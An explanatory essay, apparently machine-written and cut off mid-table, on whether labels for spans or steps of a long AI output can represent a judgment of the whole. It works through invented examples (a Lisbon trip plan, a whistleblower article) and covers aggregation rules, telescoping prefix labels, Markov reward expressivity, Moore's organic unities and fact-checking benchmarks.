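# Whether judgments of spans and steps can capture the quality of a long output

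## Labels on parts, judgments of the whole, and how they are combined

AI systems now produce outputs that run to many pages or many actions, such as research reports, proofs, stories, translations, and plans that an agent then carries out. People and models judge these outputs to compare systems or to train them. A judge can either read the complete output and give it one verdict, or label each part and use a formula to combine the labels into a score. A score built from parts can miss qualities of the whole output, but it is harder than it seems to tell which qualities it misses and under what conditions.

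Take a small invented case. Someone asks a model to arrange a trip to Lisbon and gets back four bookings:

- a direct flight from Toronto, landing on 14 May
- a well-reviewed hotel near the center, three nights from 11 May
- a walking tour on 15 May
- a direct flight home on 17 May

A labeler who checks each booking in a trip separately finds nothing wrong. The prices are fair, the hotel is good, and the tour has places left. But the traveler lands on the day the hotel reservation ends and has nowhere to sleep for three nights.

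A *span* is a continuous stretch of text, from a phrase to a few sentences. A *step* is one move in a solution or a plan, though software often splits text into steps mechanically, for instance at every blank line. A *local label* is a judgment of one part of an output, such as a span, a sentence, a step or an action. A *whole-output judgment* is a single judgment of the complete output, which can be a score, a preference between two outputs, or a pass/fail verdict.

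### Why evaluators began to label parts

One score for a long text carries very little information. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) start from the problem that an annotator's preference for one long answer over another does not show which part contained what kind of error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) explain what step labels add in mathematics. If a solution is correct, labels on the steps and a label on the result give the same information, that everything is correct. If it is incorrect, both show that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where it is.

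When a judge compares two essays on ten equally weighted criteria at once, a difference in originality enters the overall comparison at a tenth of its size, mixed with differences in coherence, style and the other criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal analysis that puts this dilution at order $1/K^2$ per criterion for $K$ equally weighted criteria, and uses it to argue for judging one criterion at a time.

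Labeling parts of an output need not take much longer than judging the whole. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in pairs of long answers, tick reasons, and pick the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for picking the better answer alone, probably because most of the time in both tasks goes to careful reading. Agreement on the exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to incomplete marking rather than real disagreement, since annotators didn't have to mark every flaw. Even if that is right, the absence of a mark in such data is only weak evidence that a span is fine.

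Many of these labels end up in training. The usual recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, begins with a language model that can follow instructions. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and fit a *reward model*, a second model that assigns each output $y$ a number $r(y)$. In the standard fit, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

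$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so a gap of 0 means a coin toss and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs with higher scores. A quality that leaves no trace in the score gets no support from this process.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution or of an agent's trajectory (the record of its actions). An *outcome reward* is a single score for the final result, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge checks the output against. Each criterion covers one aspect of quality rather than one part of the text. A criterion such as "states the emergency referral clearly"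 applies to the whole answer, so the judge may well have read all of it, but a formula still has to combine the verdicts on the separate criteria.

People discussing local labels can easily confuse three separate things: how much of the output the labeler saw, what the label is about, and which rule combines the labels. A labeling scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### What the labeler saw

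An *isolated label* comes from a judge who sees only the part, a *prefix label* from one who has also read everything before it, and a *full-context label* from one who has the complete output. In the Lisbon plan, the isolated labeler passes the hotel. A prefix labeler, who has just read that the flight lands on 14 May, marks the hotel as wrong. If the model had listed the hotel first, the same labeler would have passed the hotel and marked the flight as wrong. The fault is an *interaction* between the two bookings, a case in which the value of one part depends on another part.

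Process reward models usually produce prefix labels. One practical reason, according to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), is that developers use these models to evaluate solutions during generation, before the later steps exist.

Some steps, however, make sense only in hindsight. A solver may try an odd-looking detour that later reasoning justifies, and a judge who reads only up to the detour tends to mark it as the first error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *GPRM*. Without the later steps, a process reward model located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6%, and missed it in 13.2%. With the later steps in view, wrong placements fell to 15.7%, but using this method in step-by-step search requires a complete continuation of each candidate step before the model can score it. Even with the full view, the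 larger GPRM model found the earliest faulty step in only 54.0% of records of failed agent runs.

A full-context label is still a local label, because the judge has read the whole output but answers a question about one part. So a failure of isolated labels, like the one in the Lisbon plan, is not by itself evidence against local labels in general.

### What the label is about

Lightman and colleagues had labelers mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable in context, a positive step also moved the solution forward, and everything else was negative. Labelers could also use "neutral" for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading. For their final scores, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive. This made almost no difference on their test problems, which have checkable answers. In a text meant to inform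 a reader, the same choice would hide the fact that a technically valid passage is misleading, which the reader needs to know.

The labels for research reports are quite different. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that averages four measures: the share of expected points that the report covers, the share of paragraphs that address the question, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. A report could do well on all four even if its argument is incoherent.

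A step can also be labeled by whether it is correct or by how likely a solver who continues from it is to reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They estimated the likelihood automatically by having a model finish each solution eight times from each step and recording how many endings were right. The two labels can differ because a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. Compared with a process reward model trained on human step labels, one trained on these estimates was slightly better at picking solutions with correct final answers (65.9% against 64.9% on average). It was much worse at finding the first wrong step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that balances flawed and flawless solutions, despite having over three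 times as much training data.

After the first error, it becomes unclear what counts as a correct step, because every later step builds on the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore defines correctness for prefixes, and once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer one. The last prefix is the complete solution, so its label is effectively a judgment of the whole output.

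### Which rule combines the labels

An *aggregation rule* is the formula or judge that turns many labels into one score. An *additive score* is a sum, possibly weighted, of separate labels, and a mean over a fixed number of parts is a special case. The table applies the common rules to three invented plans, whose bookings are labeled from 0 to 1. Plan A has four bookings at 0.8 each. Plan B has three perfect bookings at 1 and a bad one at 0.3. Plan C has eight bookings at 0.8 each.

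| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| All must hold (each at least 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plan B beats plan A under the sum and the mean, because its three perfect bookings make up for the bad one, but it loses under the other rules. Length also affects the scores. Plan C has more steps of the same quality as plan A's, which gives it twice plan A's sum but well under half its product. Lightman and colleagues, who used the product, noted that it slightly disfavors solutions with many steps.

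Suppose an isolated labeler gives each of the four Lisbon bookings 0.8, so the plan gets the scores in the column for plan A. Moving the hotel to 14 May makes the trip work but changes neither the labels nor the scores. No rule for combining the labels can therefore distinguish the broken plan from the repaired one.

Prefix labels change the result, because the labeler has read the flight booking before scoring the hotel that clashes with it. Suppose the labeler gives that hotel 0.1. The minimum then drops to 0.1 and the all-must-hold verdict to 0. The sum drops from 3.2 to 2.5, but adding another pleasant booking at 0.8 raises it to 3.3, so the faulty plan outscores the repaired one even though the labeler caught the fault.

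The right rule for combining step labels depends partly on what the labels mean. If each label is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that all of them are correct. If each label is instead the chance of eventual success, multiplying makes no sense, because a solution whose chance stays at 0.5 for four steps would score 0.06. The minimum fails too, because a solution that starts with a slim chance would keep that low score even after the solver finds the key idea. Zhang and colleagues, who made the eight-completion labels, found that the last step's score worked best for labels of eventual success, and the product or minimum for labels of correctness. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar split. The minimum clearly beat averaging for labels of validity, but averaging did slightly better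 for labels of redundancy.

Fields differ in how they combine scores for parts. In mathematics, many developers take the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) does this even though the mean did slightly better in its own tests. For rubrics, the default is a sum or an average, weighted where the task specifies importance, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that such a sum ignores dependencies among the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets it to zero when the output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

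Studies disagree about how much the choice of combining rule matters. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of test problems right with the product of step scores and 77.6% with the minimum. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held criteria and verdicts fixed, varied the weights and the nesting, and found no consistent improvement. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical models whose answers became much less appropriate when trained on a weighted sum. Requiring the same criteria, word for word, to hold in groups recovered a third of the loss. The most likely explanation is that the rule matters less for ranking finished outputs than for training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn which faults it can offset with points earned elsewhere. It also matters that reweighting still produces a sum, unlike requiring criteria to hold in groups.

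### Verdicts on the whole

A judge could compare whole outputs without scoring their parts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed model-written legal work at three intended levels of quality, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by comparing two complete outputs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better (a rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150) and took less than half the time. When the same lawyer scored outputs of different levels on a single criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time, so much of what separated the levels apparently fell outside the criteria. But the better outputs were also longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons with the lengths reversed and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length.

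Whole-output judgments are unreliable too, so neither kind of judgment is a gold standard. These lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues in only 66.2% of cases, and the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on 55% of their rankings of research reports. Both kinds of judgment may even share some weaknesses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that assertive or complex wording may sway annotators even when they rate specific errors.

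A *hybrid scheme* collects or uses both local labels and a judgment of the whole output. Whether one is needed depends on what local labels can capture. The soundness of an argument, the structure of a story, the strategy behind a plan and whether an account is misleading overall all seem to belong to no single part. Every scheme that builds its score from local labels might miss these qualities, or only schemes that label parts in isolation and add up the scores might. Part of the answer can be proved for the Lisbon trip, where no sum of values fixed separately for each booking can rank the matching and clashing dates correctly.

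## When a sum of part scores can represent a judgment of the whole

Reduce the Lisbon trip to two choices. The flight lands on Tuesday or Wednesday, and the hotel booking starts on Tuesday or Wednesday. Write $Q(f,h)$ for the value of the plan with flight $f$ and hotel $h$. Plans with matching dates are worth 1, and plans with clashing dates are worth 0:

$$Q(T,T)=Q(W,W)=1, \qquad Q(T,W)=Q(W,T)=0.$$

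With isolated labels $a(f)$ for the flight and $b(h)$ for the hotel, the additive score is $a(f)+b(h)$. The two matching plans together then score $a(T)+b(T)+a(W)+b(W)$. So do the two clashing plans, because they contain the same four bookings in different pairs. A sum can therefore reproduce $Q$ only if

$$Q(T,T)+Q(W,W)=Q(T,W)+Q(W,T).$$

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no choice of numbers works. The additive score with the smallest squared error gives all four plans 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish the plans that leave the traveler without a bed from those that don't.

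A sum of part scores can't even rank the matching plans above the clashing ones, which would be enough for most evaluators, who don't need exact values. The Tuesday hotel would have to score higher than the Wednesday hotel when paired with the Tuesday flight and lower when paired with the Wednesday flight, but each hotel has only one score. The same argument rules out the minimum, the product of non-negative part scores, and any other rule under which raising a part score never lowers the overall score. An evaluator could label Tuesday bookings 1 and Wednesday bookings 0 and check whether the two labels are equal, but those labels would record dates rather than quality, and the evaluator would judge quality only by comparing them.

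For an output with any fixed number of parts, a sum works exactly when replacing one part changes the value of the whole by the same amount whatever the other parts are. In other words, the parts must not interact. In symbols, for any two positions, with the remaining parts $r$ held constant,

$$Q(a,b,r)+Q(a',b',r)=Q(a,b',r)+Q(a',b,r).$$

This condition is enough because any output can be built from a reference output by swapping in its parts one at a time. Each swap changes the value by an amount that depends only on the new part, so the final value is the reference value plus one number per part. The condition is demanding. With ten parts and five options for each, an additive score has only 41 free numbers to match the values of 9,765,625 possible outputs.

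An evaluator can test the condition by swapping one section between two outputs and having a judge score the two originals and the two swapped versions. Glossaries would probably pass because their entries stand alone. Two good essays would fail if they stopped making sense after trading conclusions.

The result also depends on how one divides the output. If the flight and the hotel count as a single part, one label can record the clash, and the sum can again represent a judgment of the whole. Larger parts contain more of the interactions, but enlarging them far enough means judging the whole output at once.

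### Labels that add up to the value of the whole

Now let the labeler read what came before. Let $V(x_1,\dots,x_k)$ be the value that a judge gives to the first $k$ parts of an output, and $V(\varnothing)$ the value before the output begins. Label each part by how much it changes this value:

$$d_k = V(x_1,\dots,x_k)-V(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}).$$

When we add these labels, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

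$$d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n = V(x_1,\dots,x_n)-V(\varnothing).$$

This is a telescoping sum. Since $V(\varnothing)$ is the same for every answer to a given request, the sum ranks complete answers exactly as the judge does. This holds for any $V$, including one that depends on clashing dates or the structure of a story. So prefix labels can represent any judgment of the whole, even when they are simply added.

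The table shows the labels two judges give to the plan with the Tuesday flight and the Wednesday hotel. The careful judge expects the planner to pick the hotel date at random, and so values the plan at 0.5 until the hotel appears. The hasty judge is impressed by the flight and values the plan at 0.9 after reading that step.

| Plan so far | Careful judge's value | Label | Hasty judge's value | Label |
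|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | | 0.5 | |
| Tuesday flight | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Tuesday flight, Wednesday hotel | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Sum of labels | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |

With the Tuesday hotel instead, the careful judge's labels are 0 and +0.5, and the hasty judge's are +0.4 and +0.1. Both pairs sum to +0.5, which is correctly one point above the clashing plan.

The hasty judge's intermediate value of 0.9 did not affect the sums, and neither would any other number. The sums are right because both judges value the finished plan correctly, so using the identity still requires judging the whole output. The intermediate values matter for finding the fault, which is why evaluators wanted local labels. The hasty judge gives the flight undeserved credit and blames the hotel almost twice as much as the careful judge does.

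Judges also have to be consistent. If a judge values the first three parts at 0.7 when labeling the third part but at 0.5 when labeling the fourth, the sum will be 0.2 too high.

The labels must also be changes in value. Many process reward models, such as the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead output the probability of eventual success, and a sum of these probabilities does not telescope. A solution that stays at 0.5 for six steps and then fails would score 3.0, while one that goes from 0.5 to a correct answer in two steps would score 1.5.

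Reinforcement learning has used the telescoping identity for a different purpose since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell published *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They wanted to reward an agent for progress along the way without changing which behavior is best overall. They proved that one can safely add differences in a *potential*, a number attached to each state of the environment. Any other kind of addition may make worse behavior optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes out the total for a run of $T$ steps that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$. With potential $\Phi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, the additions contribute

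$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

In an endless run with $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential, the first term vanishes, leaving a constant that the agent can't influence. A text ends, however, so the term for its final state remains. This term is unwanted if the labels are only meant as hints, but it can serve as the judgment of the whole text if the labels are meant to add up to one.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a potential can also depend on the whole history of states. Such a potential is the formal counterpart of a prefix label. Wu, Hu and colleagues used differences in potential to train a model to write less toxic text. The classical guarantee covers a potential that stays the same over time, but in current systems the value estimates and the feedback both change during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A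 Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Judging an unfinished text

Telescoping labels shift the difficulty from choosing a rule for combining scores to assigning the scores, because the judge must rate an unfinished report. That rating depends on how the judge expects the report to continue.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person compares two unfinished routes, a short one to the left edge and another twice as long. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer route. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot reappears on the right next to the treasure, prefers the short one. Both want the robot to reach the treasure. But if the grid does not wrap around, a learner that assumes the second person's beliefs are correct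 will infer that this person values the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy propose modeling such choices as the reward so far plus a separate estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under two axioms, this model recovers people's goals even when those people have false beliefs. But one of the axioms is that a per-step reward can express those goals, which is in doubt for an output whose parts interact.

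Ordinary reward models judge unfinished answers badly. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) had reward models of several sizes pick the better of two responses. They were right 84% to 94% of the time when they saw complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when they saw the first halves, where guessing gives 50%. Nikulkov then trained models so that each intermediate score would predict the final one. This raised accuracy on first halves to between 58% and 89%, depending on the model, and barely changed accuracy on complete responses. So reward models can learn to judge unfinished answers, at least of the kind they were trained on.

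The new scores still have limits as labels. They estimate how good a response will be once a given writer completes it, so the same opening scores higher if a better writer takes over. In one example, the response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 in place of 8. The score drops sharply at the error and partly recovers as later numbers are correct, so some steps get positive labels after the list is already wrong. A model trained this way averaged 44.9 on a standard benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on step labels.

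The results in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) look more encouraging. On 50 prompts, one reward model's scores for partial responses correlated more strongly with its scores for the complete responses as the partial responses grew longer. But some of that increase is inevitable, because a longer partial response shares more text with the complete one.

Even accurate labels of this kind may be hard to train on. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each reasoning step by how much it changes average accuracy, and finds that most steps don't change it. The method therefore gives earlier steps a discounted share of later changes, so that the model has more to learn from. This counts the same change several times, so the labels no longer add up to the value of the whole.

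### What a reward for single steps can express

Some labels depend on more than the part alone but on less than the whole prefix. In reinforcement learning, a *Markov reward* is a number that depends only on the current state, the agent's action and perhaps the next state, not on how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether such rewards can express every task that a designer might have in mind. In their setting an agent follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. They considered three things that a task could be:

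- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a given length

For each of these, they found a task that no Markov reward can express. Their counterexample has the same shape as the trip. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, each with the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the task is to use each action exactly once. The trajectories $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(a_2,a_1)$ are good, and $(a_1,a_1)$ and $(a_2,a_2)$ are bad. With a reward $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the two good trajectories together earn

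$$R(s_0,a_1)+R(s_0,a_2)+\gamma\,[R(s_1,a_1)+R(s_1,a_2)],$$

and the two bad trajectories together earn the same. So the good ones cannot both come out above the bad ones. The argument for policies is similar. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, and the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A writer who may use either British or American spelling, but not mix them, has a similar task.

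The difficulty comes from accepting several alternatives whose parts can't be combined. A designer who wants one particular policy can give a reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Similarly, a sum can rank the Tuesday flight with the Tuesday hotel above every other combination. Local labels that compare an answer with a single reference answer may therefore work where local labels for open-ended writing fail.

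A sum can also rank outputs correctly despite some interactions between their parts. Suppose that, in the same environment, the only unacceptable policy is the one that uses $a_2$ in both states. Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward makes the other three policies exactly equal and this one worse. But giving $a_2$ a lower reward than the other action in both states ranks all three above it. Similarly, a sum can handle two flaws in a text that are tolerable separately but not together, as long as it is acceptable for a text with one flaw to score below a text with none.

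Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. They treat the rewards as unknowns. How often a policy visits each combination of state and action depends only on the policy and the environment, so the policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Requiring one policy to beat another by at least $\varepsilon$ is therefore a linear inequality. They use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, to find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is not positive, no Markov reward expresses the task.

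An evaluator could use the same method on local labels, with one unknown for every possible part and one inequality for every pair of outputs that a judge has ranked. For the trip, the inequalities would have no solution. The method might work for a form or a plan with limited options, but free text has far too many possible parts. The method also requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. If labelers can choose only from a few values, such as positive, neutral and negative, the problem can be much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that one such version is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

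Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so one set of part values may not work across many different prompts.

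*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends these results to tasks with several objectives. Suppose a designer has one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking follows from a fixed weighted sum of the two. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out ranking policies by the lower of their two average scores, or maximizing readability among the policies that reach a minimum accuracy. Developers can still train for such goals, but they need other algorithms.

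A designer may prefer a system that reliably scores 5 to one that scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has the higher average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each further point counts for less, and then averaging. Skalse and Abate prove that the total of a Markov reward cannot include this curve. The curve would leave the ranking of trajectories unchanged, but if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the total of one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5.

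*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) shows that, under its assumptions about what it means to prefer one policy to another, a Markov reward can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between gambles. The fifth is what *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, it means, as in the equation for the trip, that putting the same step before two different continuations must change the value of both by the same amount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly find that rational preferences that violate their additivity axiom need a multiplier for each step in addition to the reward.

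These limits change when the labeler can see earlier steps. Splitting state $s_1$ in the counterexample into "$s_1$ after $a_1$" and "$s_1$ after $a_2$" makes a suitable reward easy to write down. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. But the labeler often needs very little of the history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes devices that keep just enough memory to make an ordinary per-step reward possible. In one of its examples, an agent that reaches a market earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the device only has to store which metal the agent collected. Similarly, someone labeling the hotel in the trip example only needs to know the arrival date. Memory helps less when the reward depends on a state that the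 labeler can't observe.

When a labeler reads the full prefix, each prefix is a separate state, so the environment branches like a tree. Skalse and Abate note that their result on risk does not hold in such environments, but they set this exception aside because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the reward. For text, the telescoping labels are such a reward, and constructing them requires a judge who can value prefixes.

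The result on several objectives still holds in a tree, because it concerns averages over many outputs. Suppose a system writes accurate but unreadable reports half the time and readable but inaccurate ones the other half. If each report scores 0 or 1 on each quality, the system averages 0.5 on both, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5, even though the minimum for each report is 0. Although telescoping labels can represent the minimum for each report, no score for individual reports can represent the minimum of the averages.

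### How a high average hides a bad whole

Sometimes the labels are fine and only the rule is wrong. Suppose a solution has 60 steps, each step is right with probability 0.99, and errors occur independently. The average accuracy of a step is 99%, but the probability that the entire solution is right is

$$0.99^{60}\approx 0.55.$$

For a 95% chance that the whole solution is right, each step would have to be right about 99.915% of the time.

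If step errors aren't independent, it is even harder to infer the share of flawless solutions from average step accuracy. When solutions have 60 steps and average step accuracy is 99%, 40% of solutions are flawless if none contains more than one error, but 99% are flawless if all the errors fall in the same 1% of solutions.

The labeler doesn't need to see more text to solve this problem. Given correct labels for the steps, the all-must-hold rule gives the right verdict. Even a sum can work if the labels are probabilities and one adds their logarithms, since

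$$\log(p_1p_2\cdots p_{60})=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_{60}.$$

On this scale a certain error counts as minus infinity, and no number of good steps can make up for it.

If a solution passes only when every step is judged correct, labeling mistakes make long solutions more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a labeler independently rejects 1% of correct steps by mistake, a flawless solution with 60 steps has only a 55% chance of passing.

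### Moore's organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic when the two differ. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, he argued, and mere consciousness does not always add much to the things it is part of, but consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) discusses another case, in which someone enjoys another person's suffering. Because pleasure is good, a sum implies that the enjoyment makes things better, but most people would say that it makes things worse.

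Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it, so his values for parts correspond to isolated labels. His principle covers both the trip, where the sum fails, and a proof made worthless by a single wrong step. Moore did not anticipate the test for interactions, because he asked only whether the sum equals the value of the whole. Wholes that are always worth twice the sum of their parts would be organic by his definition, but the sum would still rank them perfectly.

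The principle is also compatible with the telescoping sum, in which each label measures what a part adds in its context. Moore accepted that a thing's existence can be far more desirable in some circumstances than in others, but he refused to count this as the value of the thing itself. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even a part's intrinsic value can change with its context. The disagreement matters little for scoring an output, because an evaluator can reach the same total by keeping the labels constant and adding a term for the whole, or by letting the labels depend on context.

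Not all philosophers accept the principle, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it. One reply that Heathwood reports resembles treating the flight and the hotel as a single part. On this view, only being pleased about something in particular has value, because simply being pleased is too unspecific. The parts being summed then already include the combination that caused the problem.

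### Three meanings of "local labels cannot capture it"

Someone who says that local labels cannot capture a quality of the whole may be making any of three claims:

- **The labeler sees too little.** Isolated labels for the flight and the hotel cannot reveal that the dates clash. An evaluator can test this claim by giving the labeler more of the output and checking whether the labels change.
- **The rule loses what the labels contain.** A labeler may mark the one wrong step in a solution, and the average may still be 0.98. Here the test is to combine the same labels under a different rule.
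- **Nobody can produce the right labels reliably.** Telescoping labels can represent any judgment of the whole, but they require a judge who can value the finished output, and they only locate its faults if the judge can also value unfinished ones. Mathematics cannot settle whether such judges exist. Evaluators have to measure how well people and models do it, and the answer may change as models improve.

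## True statements that add up to a misleading account

Suppose an engineer called Mara reports a safety fault to a regulator. Her employer dismisses her, she takes a job with a competitor, and the regulator fines the employer. A journalist describes all four events but puts the dismissal and the new job before Mara's report to the regulator. Every statement in the article is true, but the changed order suggests that Mara was taking revenge on a former employer, rather than that her employer punished her for reporting the fault.

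If each event were labeled in isolation, both accounts would get the same labels, so no rule for combining the labels could tell the accounts apart. The same was true of the two Lisbon plans.

### Checking a text one fact at a time

Many automatic checkers of long texts follow a design that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). A person or a model first splits the text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then decides for each fact whether a trusted source $C$, such as Wikipedia, supports it. The score is the share of supported facts:

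$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C\text{ supports }a].$$

Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit for checking factual support. In biographies written by ChatGPT, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3% and those of PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. An automatic version of the method estimated these scores with an error of less than 2% and was cheap enough to apply to thousands of texts.

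Min and colleagues say the formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. They chose biographies because these roughly meet the conditions. They also point out that the score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

The formula also depends on judging each fact independently, which was not always possible even in biographies. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and one reason they did so was that it depended on an earlier, unsupported fact.

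A biography can also get a perfect score without describing any real person. If two people share a name, a model may combine the career of one with the family of the other, and a checker that looks up each fact separately will find support for every one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) proposes a fix that still uses local labels. The checker groups the facts by paragraph and has to verify every fact in a group against information about the same person.

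### MontageLie: true events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice a false order of events. They named their benchmark MontageLie after film montage, in which editors give real scenes a new meaning by rearranging them. They built each item in four steps:

1. They took a long source, either the transcript of a TV episode or a literary text, together with a correct summary of it.
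2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, split the summary into a chronological list of events.
3. A program shuffled the list to a set degree.
4. GPT-4o mini wrote a fluent text in the new order, adding one event at a time. Its instructions at each step were that the new event happened after everything already in the text.

The *shuffle degree* is the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. With $n$ events and $I$ reversed pairs, it is

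$$D=\frac{I}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The misleading account of Mara's case puts her report after the dismissal and the new job, although it came before both. This reverses two of the six pairs of events, so $D\approx0.33$, which would count as hard in MontageLie. Its four levels are easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). A lie with a low $D$ is hard to detect because most of the order is still correct.

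The benchmark has 1,303 items, each with one lie per level. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. Two annotators, one of them an author, checked 200 of the lies. Depending on the level, they found that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100%, the events were intact in 98% to 100%, and the text read smoothly in 94% to 98%. For meaning, they judged only whether it had changed, which is a weaker test than whether a reader would be seriously misled.

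Zheng and colleagues rated each checker by its *AUC-ROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct text scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two correct texts score 0.9 and 0.7, and two lies score 0.8 and 0.6. The correct text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. A checker that scores texts at random, or gives every text the same score, gets 50%.

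| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (with GPT-4o mini) | Separate facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
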